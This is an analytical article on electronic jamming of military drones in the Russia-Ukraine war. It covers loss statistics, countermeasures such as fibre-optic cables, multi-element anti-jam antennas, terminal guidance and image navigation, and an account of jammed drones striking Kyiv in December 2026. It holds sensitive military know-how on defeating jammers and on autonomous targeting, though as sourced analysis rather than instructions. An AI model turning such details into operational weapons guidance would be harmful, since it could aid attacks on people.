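Following a jammed drone back to its operator would also be difficult. The jammer has to leave satellite navigation working so that the drone can return. The pursuers then need a drone or a chain of observers to keep it in sight behind the operator's own lines. A quadcopter flying at 15 metres per second takes about five and a half minutes to cover 5 km. Crews can make this tactic useless by launching from one place and hiding in another. An enemy with the right receivers may find it easier to locate the operator's transmitter directly.

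### Wasting flight time

A drone whose default is to hover or circle until its link returns loses flight time. The Hornet Mini could fly for about 20 minutes, so five minutes of waiting would use up about a quarter of its flight. If it flew on instead, it might leave the jammed area and regain its link.

The Shahed wastes its fuel for a different reason. It is a one-way attack drone that normally flies to stored coordinates without an operator, so jammers target its satellite navigation. Oleh Katkov, an analyst at the Ukrainian military news and consulting group Defense Express, told Kyiv Post that the drone can miss its target inside the jammed area, regain its position on the far side, then turn around and fly back into the jamming. It may keep circling until it runs out of fuel or is shot down. The Ukrainian analyst Petro Chernyk also described Shaheds changing course and crashing when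 their fuel ran out, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine successfully adapting to counter Russian drones*.

A jammed Shahed that circles has not followed a fail-safe default and aborted its attack, but the jamming still stops it from reaching its target. Programming a drone to continue its attack therefore gains little if it has no other way to find the target.

Some of what people call jamming in Ukraine is probably spoofing. Kyiv Post reported that during drone attacks, phones in Kyiv sometimes showed the wrong time and a location in Belarus, China or the Arctic Ocean. Ukraine's counts of drones lost to electronic warfare may therefore include both spoofed and jammed drones.

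### Russian long-range drones recorded as lost

The best figures on electronic warfare cover Shaheds and the decoys Russia launches with them. Most of these figures come from Ukraine's air force, and outside analysts rely heavily on its reports. The air force has an obvious interest in showing that its defences work, and outsiders can check a damaged building more easily than a drone that vanished over a field.

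In the first half of 2024, the commander of Ukraine's air force gave a total for drones destroyed, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Commander of Ukraine's Air Force posts video of combat work* (2024). By that autumn, the air force was also reporting drones "lost" to electronic warfare. The Institute for the Study of War compared two nights of those reports, and Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* (2024) published the result.

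For the spring of 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security counted "lost" drones separately from those shot down, but did not give a cause for the losses. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) covers the whole of 2025 for the same institute. It counts every drone that did not hit a target as an "interception", whether it was jammed, was shot down or broke down.

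The figures for 2026 also group jamming with other causes of drone losses. The German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026) gave an overall interception rate for February. By September the air force was reporting the share of jet-powered drones it had "shot down or jammed", according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reported figures from Ukraine's General Staff for late November.

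| Period | Drones launched | Outcome | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to late June 2024 | 2,277 | 86% destroyed | Ukrainska Pravda |
| 2 October 2024 | 105 | 22% lost to electronic warfare, 74% shot down | Ukrinform |
| Night of 1–2 December 2024 | 110 | 45% lost to electronic warfare | United24 Media |
| 1 March to 12 May 2025 | 7,974 | 35% lost, cause not given; 53% downed; 12.5% hit | Institute for Science and International Security |
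| All of 2025 | 54,538 | 13% hit; all others counted as intercepted | Anokhin |
| February 2026 | Not given | 87% intercepted | Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung |
| 30 September 2026 | Jet-powered drones only | 84% shot down or jammed | NV |
| One week in late November 2026 | Jet-powered and other drones | 77% of jets shot down, 91% of others neutralised | Vivdych |

None of these figures gives jamming's share for a full year. The rise from 22% to 45% in late 2024 compares two nights, and the 35% for 2025 covers about ten weeks. For 2026, only loose limits are possible. In February, interceptor drones made about a third of interceptions, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, or about 29% of drones launched. That leaves 58% of drones launched for guns, missiles, aircraft and electronic warfare together, so jamming's share could have been anywhere below that.

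Decoys make the "lost" category even harder to interpret, because a decoy may have no target and fly until its fuel runs out. Anokhin estimated that attack drones made up 59% of launches in 2025. If that share held in the spring, about 3,270 of the 7,974 drones were decoys. That is more than the 2,785 recorded as lost, so by number alone every lost drone could have been a decoy. Some were real attack drones, however. Espreso's *Ukraine harvests jammed Russia's 'kamikaze' drones, including upgraded versions* (2025) reports that in February 2025 Ukraine was recovering attack drones it had jammed, including upgraded versions.

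The number of lost drones also overstates how many hits jamming prevented, since Ukraine would have shot down many of those drones anyway. About 19% of the drones not recorded as lost that spring hit their targets (999 of 5,189). If jamming caused all 2,785 losses, and those drones would otherwise have hit their targets at the same rate, it prevented roughly 540 hits. The true number could be higher, because without jamming the gunners would have faced about 50% more drones. It could also be much lower if most of the lost drones were decoys.

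By Anokhin's count, the share of Shahed launches that ended in a hit rose from about 3% in January and February 2025 to 17% in December. He attributed part of the increase to new antennas that resist jamming, but also mentioned targets closer to the front, live cameras that let operators adjust the route, and the number of drones wearing down the defences. His figures can't show how much each factor contributed.

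In 2026 the air force changed how it tracks drones between regions, which makes comparisons with earlier years even harder. It made the change because a drone could drop out of the statistics under the old method when it crossed a regional boundary, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Air Force fundamentally changes how it tracks Russian Shaheds* (2026). It isn't clear how many drones dropped out this way, or whether any of them were counted as "lost".

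*A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia also increased its launches of jet-powered drones, from about 350 in June to 1,500 in July. Ukraine then stopped a smaller share of the drones launched. In October, when nearly half the jets were getting past its defences, Ukraine's leadership set new tasks for electronic warfare, according to *Ukraine’s war leadership sets new electronic warfare tasks* (Mukhina, 2026). In the November week that Vivdych covered, Ukraine failed to shoot down 255 jets. Jamming may still have made some of those miss, since the count of jets stopped includes only those shot down.

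## How have drone makers responded to jamming?

Drone makers have responded mainly by protecting the signal, so that the operator stays in control, or by letting the drone do part of its job without a signal. A drone with a protected signal uses its fail-safe default less often, and onboard software gives designers new defaults to choose from. Many newer drones combine the two approaches.

### Fibre-optic cable

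A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. Commands and video travel through the cable, so an enemy has no radio link to jam. IntelliNews' *Russia updates its drones to hit moving targets using "mesh" radios* reports that Russian forces pioneered the technique, Ukraine then adopted it, and Hezbollah has since used similar drones against Israel.

Use of fibre-optic drones surged in the autumn of 2024, particularly in Russia's Kursk region, which Ukrainian troops had entered, according to CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia’s Battlefields*. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reports that Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles than Russia in Kursk and that these drones contributed to this. Ukrainian forces withdrew in March 2025. The Atlantic Council's information on where the drones struck comes from videos by Russian war bloggers, who have little reason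 to post failures.

Ukraine's military received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through its Defense Procurement Agency in 2025 and about 344,000 more in under four months of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). The monthly rate nearly tripled. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reported in September that the share of drones using a cable in Ukraine's National Guard had risen from about 20% to 70%.

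The cable on a fibre-optic drone limits its range, and the cable's weight reduces the explosives or batteries it can carry. Soldiers told CEPA that the drones take a long time to prepare and that loose cable sometimes stops vehicles by wrapping around their wheels. Sharp rises in component prices have also put supply contracts at risk. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), a drone officer in one National Guard brigade said the state supplied at most about a third of the fibre-optic drones the brigade's units needed.

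A cable can snag or break, so designers still have to choose a default, but an enemy can't break the cable with a jammer. If 5 out of 100 cables fail and those drones drop harmlessly to the ground, a fleet that would have scored 50 hits loses two or three of them, however many jammers the enemy buys. The owner can therefore keep a fail-safe default without giving the enemy a cheap way to stop every attack.

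### Changing frequencies and adding relays

Radio links can also survive jamming by moving to a frequency the enemy isn't jamming. Jammers transmit at 50 watts or more, far more than a drone's own radios, according to РБК-Україна's *Штучний інтелект та "автопілот"* (2026), which interviewed Ukrainian manufacturers. But a jammer has to cover the frequency the drone is using. If a 50-watt jammer spreads its noise evenly over ten bands instead of one, each band gets 5 watts, and the jammer can cut the link from only about a third as far away.

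The American company Skydio built its X2 reconnaissance drone to US military requirements dating from the early 2010s, and the drone couldn't switch frequencies. Russian jamming broke its radio links in Ukraine in 2022, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar based on dozens of interviews. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times while developing a successor that resists jamming.

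Another American company, Shield AI, gave its V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft a more powerful radio that hops between frequencies. The V-BAT later passed a Ukrainian test with seven jammers running at once. By then it also carried software that estimates its position without satellites, so the result can't be attributed to the radio alone. Such aircraft are hard to get in large numbers. Ukraine ordered more than 200 drones from Shield AI when the company could build 120 a year.

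A relay is a second transmitter, often on another drone, that passes signals between the operator and the attacking drone. It helps against jamming because it can be much closer to the attacking drone than the operator is, so the commands arrive much stronger. A relay can also pass signals over a hill that would otherwise block them. However, it often requires a second aircraft, and CSIS notes that relays are not always available or reliable in combat.

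Russia has used relays to let operators control long-range drones that used to fly without them. IntelliNews describes Russian drones that hit moving targets using mesh radios, which pass signals from one drone to the next. Some of Russia's Shahed-type drones have also carried mobile phone modems since 2026, according to LB.ua (2026). These links give the enemy something new to jam, but a drone with stored coordinates can presumably still fly to them when the link fails.

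Better radios don't necessarily weaken the incentive to build drones that keep attacking. In the example with 100 drones, the enemy jams a returning fleet unless jamming costs more than 50V. If a better radio raises that cost from 10V to 30V, the enemy still jams and the returning fleet still scores nothing, but the enemy no longer jams a continuing fleet. This assumes that jamming, when used, still works on every drone. If a better radio gets some drones through, a returning fleet also benefits.

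### Antennas that reject jamming

Makers of long-range attack drones such as the Shahed need to protect the satellite navigation signal from jamming. Russia has fitted the Shahed-type drones it builds, which it calls Gerans, with antennas that can block noise from particular directions.

Each of these antennas has several elements, which work as small antennas. The receiver can compare the signals at different elements to find the direction of a jammer, then create a blind spot there while still receiving the satellites. The number of jammers an antenna can resist is generally limited to one fewer than its number of elements. An antenna with 16 elements can resist 15 jammers, according to Nordsint's *Geraniums in Bloom* (2026).

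Russia introduced a four-element antenna on the Geran-2 in mid-2023, and later versions had 12 and 16 elements, according to LB.ua. In September 2026, *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that Ukraine expected 20-element antennas that month. On 9 October, *Росіяни на антенах «Шахедів» вдвічі збільшили кількість елементів* (Укрінформ, 2026) reported that Shaheds were using 32 elements, double the earlier number, which suggests Russia moved more or less directly from 16 to 32.

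By the one-fewer rule, a defender needed jammers in four different directions to overwhelm the 2023 antenna and would need them in 32 to overwhelm the newest one. In practice, the number also depends on the jammers' strength and position. УНН's *рф оснастила "Шахеди", якими атакує Київ, новими 32-елементними антенами* (2026) reports that the new antenna makes the drone's satellite navigation twice as hard to jam.

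The Geran's default is to continue when jammed, with or without the antenna. According to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, even an early version carried inertial navigation, which estimates position from the drone's own movements, to keep it near its route when the satellite signal failed. The antenna mainly affects how long a jammed Geran can stay on course. Russia has also updated the inertial systems, according to 24 Канал's *Росія модернізує "Шахеди" й ракети для обходу РЕБ* (2026).

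### Finishing an attack on a locked target

Onboard software most often takes over only at the end of the flight, in what is called terminal guidance. The pilot flies the drone by hand to the target area, finds a target on the video and marks it. The software then tracks the target on camera and steers the drone into it. Once the target is marked, the drone no longer needs its link to the pilot, but the pilot can still make small corrections if the link survives.

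The TFL-1, a widely used Ukrainian system made by The Fourth Law, steers an FPV drone through the last 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine (2025). The small jammers that Russian troops place around valuable equipment reach only about 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS. A pilot can therefore lock onto the target before the drone enters the jammed area. Another Ukrainian system, ZIR, can lock onto a target from 1 km away.

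A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds, and during that time it has a fail-operational default. Before the pilot locks a target, the drone has nothing to attack, so its older default still applies. Terminal guidance does little against jamming that covers the whole approach, because the drone may never get close enough for the pilot to find a target.

Some makers have also tried to help with the approach. The VGI-9, another Ukrainian system, shows the pilot how strong the interference is and has cruise control. When the link starts to fail, the pilot can switch this on, and the drone holds its height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming. CSIS calls this a fail-safe because it stops the drone from crashing. The drone keeps flying towards the enemy, but it doesn't attack anything until the pilot regains the link and locks a target.

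Drones also lose their links without jamming. The Hornet, an attack drone made by Perennial Autonomy, stays in contact with its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal but can lose the signal in a steep dive or a sharp turn. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that target lock lets the Hornet finish its attack anyway, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026).

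Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reported in June that pilots still flew Ukrainian drones by hand most of the way to the target, with software steering only the last part.

### How much terminal guidance improves hit rates

In the best-known estimate, CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Several people in Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed with those figures. Kirichenko (2025) starts from a higher baseline. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* gives TFL-1 results from trials and one brigade's early combat use. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They’re Already Winning* reports The Fourth Law's own claim.

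| Source | Without guidance | With guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews with Ukrainian forces and companies |
| Kirichenko | 30–50% | About 80% | General figure for FPV drones |
| UAS Vision | Not given | 100% | 10 trial launches |
| UAS Vision | Not given | About 50% | First 20 combat uses by one brigade |
| Litnarovych | Not given | 2–4 times as effective | Maker's claim |

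These figures describe different pilots. CSIS says guidance makes strikes three to four times as likely to succeed, which fits a rise from 20% to 70–80%. Starting from 10%, they would be seven to eight times as likely to succeed. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots already succeed 30–50% of the time, close to Kirichenko's baseline. For them, a rise to 70–80% would make strikes 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely to succeed. Much of the gain from guidance may therefore come from making up for inexperience.

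The combat result is lower than the interview estimates, but it comes from only about 20 uses. With about 10 successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. The ten successful trials are also a small sample, and trials rarely reproduce everything that goes wrong in battle. It is unclear whether any of the figures count drones that lost contact before the pilot could lock a target as misses. If they don't, the rates overstate how well guidance protects a whole mission from jamming.

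More recent claims are no more precise. *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (Smith, April 2026) reported that the makers of another drone with the TFL-1 still claimed an improvement of two to four times.

Even the low end of that claim would make guidance worth buying. Guidance adds about 10% to the price of one night-flying FPV drone, which sells for 48,000 hryvnias, or roughly $1,100, according to RazomUA's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*. If the drone hits twice as often, the cost per hit falls by 45%. A unit would break even if its hit rate rose from 20% to 22%.

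In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with onboard AI, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance, and predicted that this would increase killing power twelve-fold. The twelve-fold figure seems too high, because if half of a fleet hits three or four times as often, the whole fleet gets only 2 to 2.5 times as many hits. By August 2026 Zhluktenko was saying that a considerable share of modern Ukrainian drones had target lock, but he gave no number.

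### Flying to a planned place by stored images

Onboard cameras can also replace satellite navigation. The drone takes pictures of the ground, compares them with images stored before take-off, and uses any match to correct its estimated position. It navigates this way to a place that a person has already chosen to attack.

Russia uses a system of this kind, called Susanin, on the Geran-5 K5-K, a jet-powered drone that carries 90 kg up to 1,000 km and cruises at more than 450 km/h. Russian sources claim accuracy to within a few metres (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Geran-5 K5-K and Russia’s Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation*). Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said in October 2026 that both the Geran-4 and the Geran-5 now had image navigation (NV, 2026, *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation*). The stored pictures include Google map imagery (Murdoch,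 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*).

Jammers can't block a drone's view of the ground, but navigating by that view depends on weather and terrain. Kryzhanivska writes that fog, heavy rain and darkness sharply reduce Susanin's effectiveness, and that it is nearly useless over water, snowfields, steppe and desert. New buildings or floods can outdate its stored images. It works best over cities, which have straight lines and strong contrasts, and over plains with roads and rivers to follow.

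Susanin works alongside the drone's other navigation systems. Satellite navigation, when available, narrows the area the software must search for a match. If the software finds no match at a planned checkpoint, the drone uses inertial navigation to fly on to the next one, which is a fail-operational default for lost navigation. The drone needs no commands to do this, so jamming an operator's link would not stop the attack.

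An adviser to Ukraine's president told Stanovych (2026, *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*) that Russia is now studying navigation by the Earth's magnetic field. The adviser had already warned that Ukraine might have to turn off road and highway lights if camera-guided drones attacked in large numbers at night. Susanin is mainly a daytime system, but lit roads could give its camera something to match after dark.

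Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a 60 km strip of electronic warfare systems along the Russian border. According to CSIS, some follow routes of more than 1,000 points, planned to avoid air defences, and compare their surroundings with stored satellite and terrain data. The Lyutyi, which reportedly carried out up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flies part of its route by itself, but an operator still mostly controls its final approach by hand. Ukrainian officials wouldn't tell CSIS how the link between operator and drone works at such long range.

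Operation Spiderweb combined a planned route with human selection of targets. In June 2025 Ukraine hid quadcopters in trucks, drove them within range of air bases deep inside Russia and launched them at the aircraft there. According to Just Security, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal, and onboard software could identify and prioritise targets. 24 Канал reports that drones that lost their signal followed their programmed route and hit the chosen targets automatically. Neither account gives the number of drones that did so or establishes that jamming caused the signal loss. Parked aircraft are much easier to find from a stored plan than vehicles that may drive away.

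### Choosing a target on board

Drones that choose their own targets go further. A person may set the area and the kind of target, but the software decides which object to attack. The evidence that armies use such drones is much weaker than the evidence that they use terminal guidance.

The strongest case is Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence calls an autonomous weapon. Just Security reports that it can operate even where jamming prevents radio control. This is evidence of what the drone can do, but it does not establish how often Russian crews let the software choose targets or how many targets it has hit this way. CSIS concluded that autonomous systems were not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine, but it interviewed Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American companies, who may have known little about a new Russian drone.

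It is less clear whether the Turkish Kargu-2 attacked autonomously in Libya. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described its use against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to its operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous, but its maker, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out its precision strikes, according to Just Security. The missing connection is consistent with either account, because a Kargu-2 could have lost its link after an operator locked a target, or it could have found the target itself.

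Loose use of the word "autonomous" adds to the confusion. The Modern War Institute article about commander's intent calls Ukraine's new strike drones semi-autonomous in one passage and refers to a lethal autonomous version in another. According to CSIS, Ukraine has no legal definition of the term, and its military often uses it for any uncrewed system.

Ukrainian software already does part of the target selection. ZIR can detect vehicles and people by itself, and its maker wants future versions to search a zone and attack what they find. Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (October 2026) quotes a Ukrainian soldier who said that AI could spot a target a kilometre away and draw a box around it before the soldier could see it. A pilot who then approves the target still makes the choice, but the software has selected the candidates. If the pilot can't make out what is in the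 box, approving it is a much weaker check than identifying the target independently.

Some makers hold back a capability they already have. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets, and by some measures could work as autonomous weapons. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to approve each attack, according to Just Security. Under this rule, the Altius can't attack if jamming cuts the link before the operator approves. Changing the rule would make the same drone an autonomous weapon.

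Ukrainian makers told РБК-Україна that they would not trust AI to choose targets, because it could mistake a civilian or a civilian vehicle for a military target. Valle says full autonomy may be technically possible but is probably not what armed forces want. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (September 2026) reports that AI can't yet fully replace the operator.

The research behind such drones predates the war in Ukraine. The Pentagon's CODE programme, which DARPA announced in 2015, aimed to let a group of aircraft find, track and attack targets under one human supervisor. In 2018 DARPA reported a test in Arizona with up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. When they lost communications, the aircraft kept to their commander's plan and went after both planned targets and ones that appeared during the mission, against simulated air defences. The test showed that a group could continue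 a mission under jamming, but not how well the software could tell soldiers from civilians in a real war.

### Did jamming cause these changes?

Jamming explains the use of fibre-optic drones better than it explains the other changes described here. The cable makes a drone heavier, slower to prepare and shorter in range. It also keeps the video clear when the drone drops behind a hill, but an army probably wouldn't buy hundreds of thousands of cables for that alone. The spread of these drones suggests that many units would rather accept the drawbacks than lose the pilot's control to jamming.

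Geran long-range drones attack without an operator because of distance, not jamming. An ordinary control radio can't reach a drone hundreds of kilometres away, so the first Gerans flew to stored coordinates. Jamming of satellite navigation then gave Russia a reason to add better antennas and cameras. Camera navigation is much older, and Kryzhanivska compares Susanin to the image matching on American Tomahawk cruise missiles.

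Jamming is only one reason to use terminal guidance. CSIS gives four main reasons why FPV attacks fail: pilot error, electronic warfare, terrain that blocks the radio, and moving targets. Terminal guidance helps with all four. For example, video and commands can lag by two or three seconds, and a truck at 10 metres per second moves 20 to 30 metres in that time. Software on the drone avoids that delay, which is useful even when nobody is jamming. Terminal guidance costs so little that the other three problems could probably have justified it on their own, though jamming made the need more urgent.

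Saving people is another strong reason for autonomy. Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia, and CSIS describes removing them from direct combat as the military's central technological aim. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, much less time than it takes to learn to fly an FPV drone by hand. According to 24 Канал, Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics said that autonomy also lets one operator control more drones. Russia has the same interest. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) cited a Russian industry source who said that AI let one operator control several FPV drones and would cut training by one to two months.

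Ukraine has expanded its use of both fibre-optic cable and terminal guidance. Both can defeat jamming, so if armies wanted guidance only for that purpose, they should lose interest in it as cables become common. Growth in both fits the idea that guidance has other benefits, but it isn't conclusive, because cables are too short for some missions and too scarce for others.

Drone makers complain about broken links, lost position and missed targets. None of the companies in these accounts says it made a drone able to continue because an enemy had learned to trigger its return or landing, as the narrow argument about fail-safe defaults would suggest. The broader argument, that vulnerable links push designers towards autonomy, has much more support. Developers who spoke to Euromaidan Press for *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* said they had built "task-level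 autonomy", such as tracking a target and steering towards it, and the article puts resistance to electronic warfare first among the benefits.

Jamming is a weaker reason to let drones choose their own targets. If a pilot can lock a target before the link fails, the drone can finish the attack without choosing one itself. Letting the drone choose becomes more useful when the jammed area is too wide for the pilot to see the target first, when the target has moved, or when an army has more drones than people to fly them. Better radios and longer cables could help with the first two problems, but they would not reduce the number of pilots an army needs.

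## What happens when jammed drones go on attacking?

A drone that keeps flying after losing its signals may reach its target, hit something else, or crash when its fuel runs out. In the most detailed public account of such an attack, a Ukrainian official said in December 2026 that jammed Russian drones were striking Kyiv more or less at random.

### The attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026

Russia launched 35 jet-powered attack drones between 7 a.m. and 6.30 p.m. on 2 December, almost all of them towards Kyiv, according to Ukrainian air force figures published by 24 Канал. The heaviest attack came between 1 and 6 p.m., when 29 drones flew at the capital. Most of them looked like the Geran-5, which flies much like a cruise missile. Air defences stopped a large share on the way in, but some hit the city and others fell on it after being shot down.

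Ukrainian authorities counted damage to 37 vehicles and seven buildings, including the National Opera House, the German Embassy and four apartment blocks, according to NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). One drone struck an infrastructure facility in the Dniprovskyi district, killing three people and injuring five, and another hit a residential building in the Solomianskyi district, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026). At the opera house, performers were rehearsing when the blast blew in the windows, and one employee died.

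The most common figure for the dead in Kyiv is nine. An early update in Meduza's *Russian drones hit central Kyiv, killing at least 6* (2026) gave six dead and 34 injured. NV later gave nine dead and 47 injured, and Укрінформ's *У Києві вже дев’ятеро загиблих і 49 постраждалих внаслідок російської атаки* (2026) gave nine and 49. The Kyiv Independent reported ten dead and more than 50 injured. The tenth death may have been outside the city, because in h.ua's digest of news reports, *Атака дронами на Київ 2 грудня* (2026), the figure of ten appears in totals that also cover the surrounding region. By the next day, h.ua was finding injury counts from 39 to 59.

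In a social media post that evening, Serhii Beskrestnov, the presidential adviser who had warned about image navigation in October, explained the pattern of strikes. He said Ukraine had protected the capital with two electronic warfare "domes", one against satellite navigation and one against radio control. The domes left the drones with only onboard guidance, so Russia was now shelling Kyiv "practically 'at random'", as translated in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*.

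The radio dome was about a month old. Moroziuk's *'Very difficult to defeat'* (2026) reports that in October Russia was using mesh radios to steer long-range drones precisely onto targets in Kyiv. Beskrestnov suspected that one to three hidden transmitters in the city were helping, possibly by guiding jet drones onto its bridges, according to Mukhina's *No alien quantum modems* (2026). Ukraine then set up jammers at hundreds of locations to cut the link. In early November Beskrestnov told 24 Канал readers that the jamming had made Russia pause and look for new solutions. If his December account is right, onboard guidance was one of them.

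According to NV, Beskrestnov also said that a Shahed that loses its remote guidance normally searches for a target until its fuel runs out, but that Russia used a different algorithm on 2 December. 24 Канал more cautiously reported that a drone could attack practically at random if it used a different algorithm. Neither account explains how the new algorithm works.

The usual default is already fail-operational, because the drone is still trying to attack, but it gives air defence crews time to shoot the drone down. A Geran-5 with a range of 1,000 km that has flown 400 km to Kyiv has fuel for another 600 km, or 80 minutes at 450 km/h. A drone that dives soon after losing its signals gives the crews far less time. Russia would therefore have had a reason to change the default even though the old one wasn't a fail-safe.

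### Did the drones really strike at random?

The claim comes from one person, Beskrestnov. NV, UNITED24 Media and 24 Канал all reported the same post, so they don't confirm each other. Beskrestnov follows Russian drones closely, but he works for Ukraine's president and had publicly praised the dome. He credits the jammers with working and draws attention to Ukraine's shortage of imported missiles. But he also admitted that jamming had not stopped the drones and might have spread the damage, which he had little reason to invent.

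"Autonomous guidance" could also mean several things. NV wrote that jamming had forced the drones to select targets with onboard systems, but in the words it quoted, Beskrestnov mentioned only guidance. A drone that navigated by its motion sensors and chose no targets would also seem to strike at random. If its heading were off by one degree for the last 20 km, it would land about 350 metres from its target, which in central Kyiv could put it on a different street.

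A drone that navigated by stored images, as Beskrestnov had said the Geran-5 could, should do better than that. If image navigation worked on 2 December, the drones should have come close to their planned targets. It may not have worked for the whole attack, because matching images is much harder in the dark and the sun sets in Kyiv shortly before 4 p.m. in early December.

Falling debris makes the strikes look more random than they were, because where a drone lands after a missile hits it is weak evidence of where it was going. The Kyiv Independent attributed damage in five districts to debris and in only two to direct hits. In the Holosiivskyi district, debris killed two people.

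It isn't clear whether a drone or falling debris damaged the German Embassy. Meduza cited a report that a drone struck near the entrance at about 4 p.m. But ForUA's *Уламки російського дрона пошкодили посольство Німеччини та Оперний театр у Києві* (2026) reports that a law enforcement officer at the scene said debris from a drone Ukraine had shot down fell on open ground nearby. If the officer was right, the best-known damage of the day is not evidence of random targeting.

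Russia's statements don't support the claim either. On 1 December its defence ministry said its drones were hitting energy and transport sites that served Ukrainian arms plants, according to Lenta.ru's *Удары ВС России по Украине 1 декабря* (2026). Two days later, Lenta.ru reported, the ministry said drones had struck a data centre north of Kyiv and two electrical substations, one of them in the west of the city, but it didn't say on which day. If it meant 2 December, and if the ministry's account is true, at least some of the drones reached targets that somebody had chosen.

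Russia's ambassador in Berlin, Sergei Nechayev, rejected accusations of deliberate strikes on civilians. According to Lenta.ru, his embassy said Germany had not shown that a Russian drone, rather than Ukrainian air defence, caused the damage near the German embassy. Neither statement mentions jamming. Russia could have blamed Ukraine's jammers for the damage, but only by admitting that its drones were missing their targets.

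Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, explained the attacks differently from his adviser, calling them "absolutely conscious, brazen, and vile Russian terror". A daytime attack on 1 December had already killed five people in Kyiv and damaged the British Embassy. The attacks were also part of a winter campaign against power, water and bridges, which Shandra described in *Russia "terrorizes Kyiv" with attack drones in broad daylight, killing nine* (2026). Germany's ambassador, Boris Ruge, said it was not yet possible to tell whether Russia had targeted his embassy, but that Russia knowingly exposed diplomatic missions in Kyiv to damage.

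Zelensky and Beskrestnov could both be right. Russian planners who knew about the domes could have sent drones at Kyiv anyway, without caring much where they landed. Jamming probably made some drones less accurate, because Ukraine had been working for months to cut the signals they used. There is much less evidence that the drones chose their own targets. Nobody seems to have published an analysis of the wreckage, which could settle the question if a memory chip survived with stored coordinates, map images or target descriptions. A map that separated direct hits from debris would also help. If the direct hits clustered around substations and bridges, the drones were probably aiming at them.

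### When nobody can call the drone back

A fail-operational default removes the operator's last chance to stop a strike. How much this matters depends on how long the drone keeps flying.

| Situation | Speed | Time without recall |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone locked onto a target 500 metres away | 25 metres per second | 20 seconds |
| Geran-5 with 100 km left to a planned target | 450 km/h | 13 minutes |
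| Geran-5 searching with fuel for 600 km | 450 km/h | Up to 80 minutes |

Being unable to recall a weapon for 20 seconds is nothing new in war, since an artillery shell can fly for longer than that and its crew can't call it back. But a lot can change at a target in 13 minutes: soldiers can surrender, an ambulance can arrive, or a bus can stop on the bridge. An operator may also notice that the target was wrong from the start, as the American crew did when it steered its bomb away from a Serbian church with three seconds left.

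During a search, the drone can also come across people who were nowhere near the target when somebody approved the attack. A longer search makes the drone more likely to find a valid target, but also more likely to make a mistake.

A ceasefire causes a similar problem. A Geran-5 with full tanks can stay up for about two and a quarter hours, so one launched just before a noon ceasefire could strike after 2 p.m. Commanders who know about a ceasefire in advance can stop launching early, but they can't do that if their government suddenly orders a halt. If a drone then hits the other side's troops two hours later, that side may not believe it was an accident. There seems to be no public record of a jammed drone breaking a ceasefire this way.

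Jammed drones can also draw other countries into a dispute. In September 2025 around 20 Russian drones, many of them decoys, entered Poland. Belarus said that jamming had sent drones off course, while Poland's government said the incursion was deliberate. As in Kyiv, outsiders found it hard to tell a jammed drone from one that flew where Russia intended.

Troops on the drone's own side are in danger too, especially near the front. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks such as the T-72, so a drone searching for the shape of a tank could easily find a friendly one. Normally an operator could call off the attack, or a friendly vehicle could identify itself by radio, but jamming can block both signals. Other weapons that could not be recalled have killed their own side. In October 1944 the American submarine Tang fired a torpedo that curved back and sank it, killing most of the crew.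 No equally clear public case involves a jammed drone, although armies have little reason to publicise one.

### The attacker's legal duties

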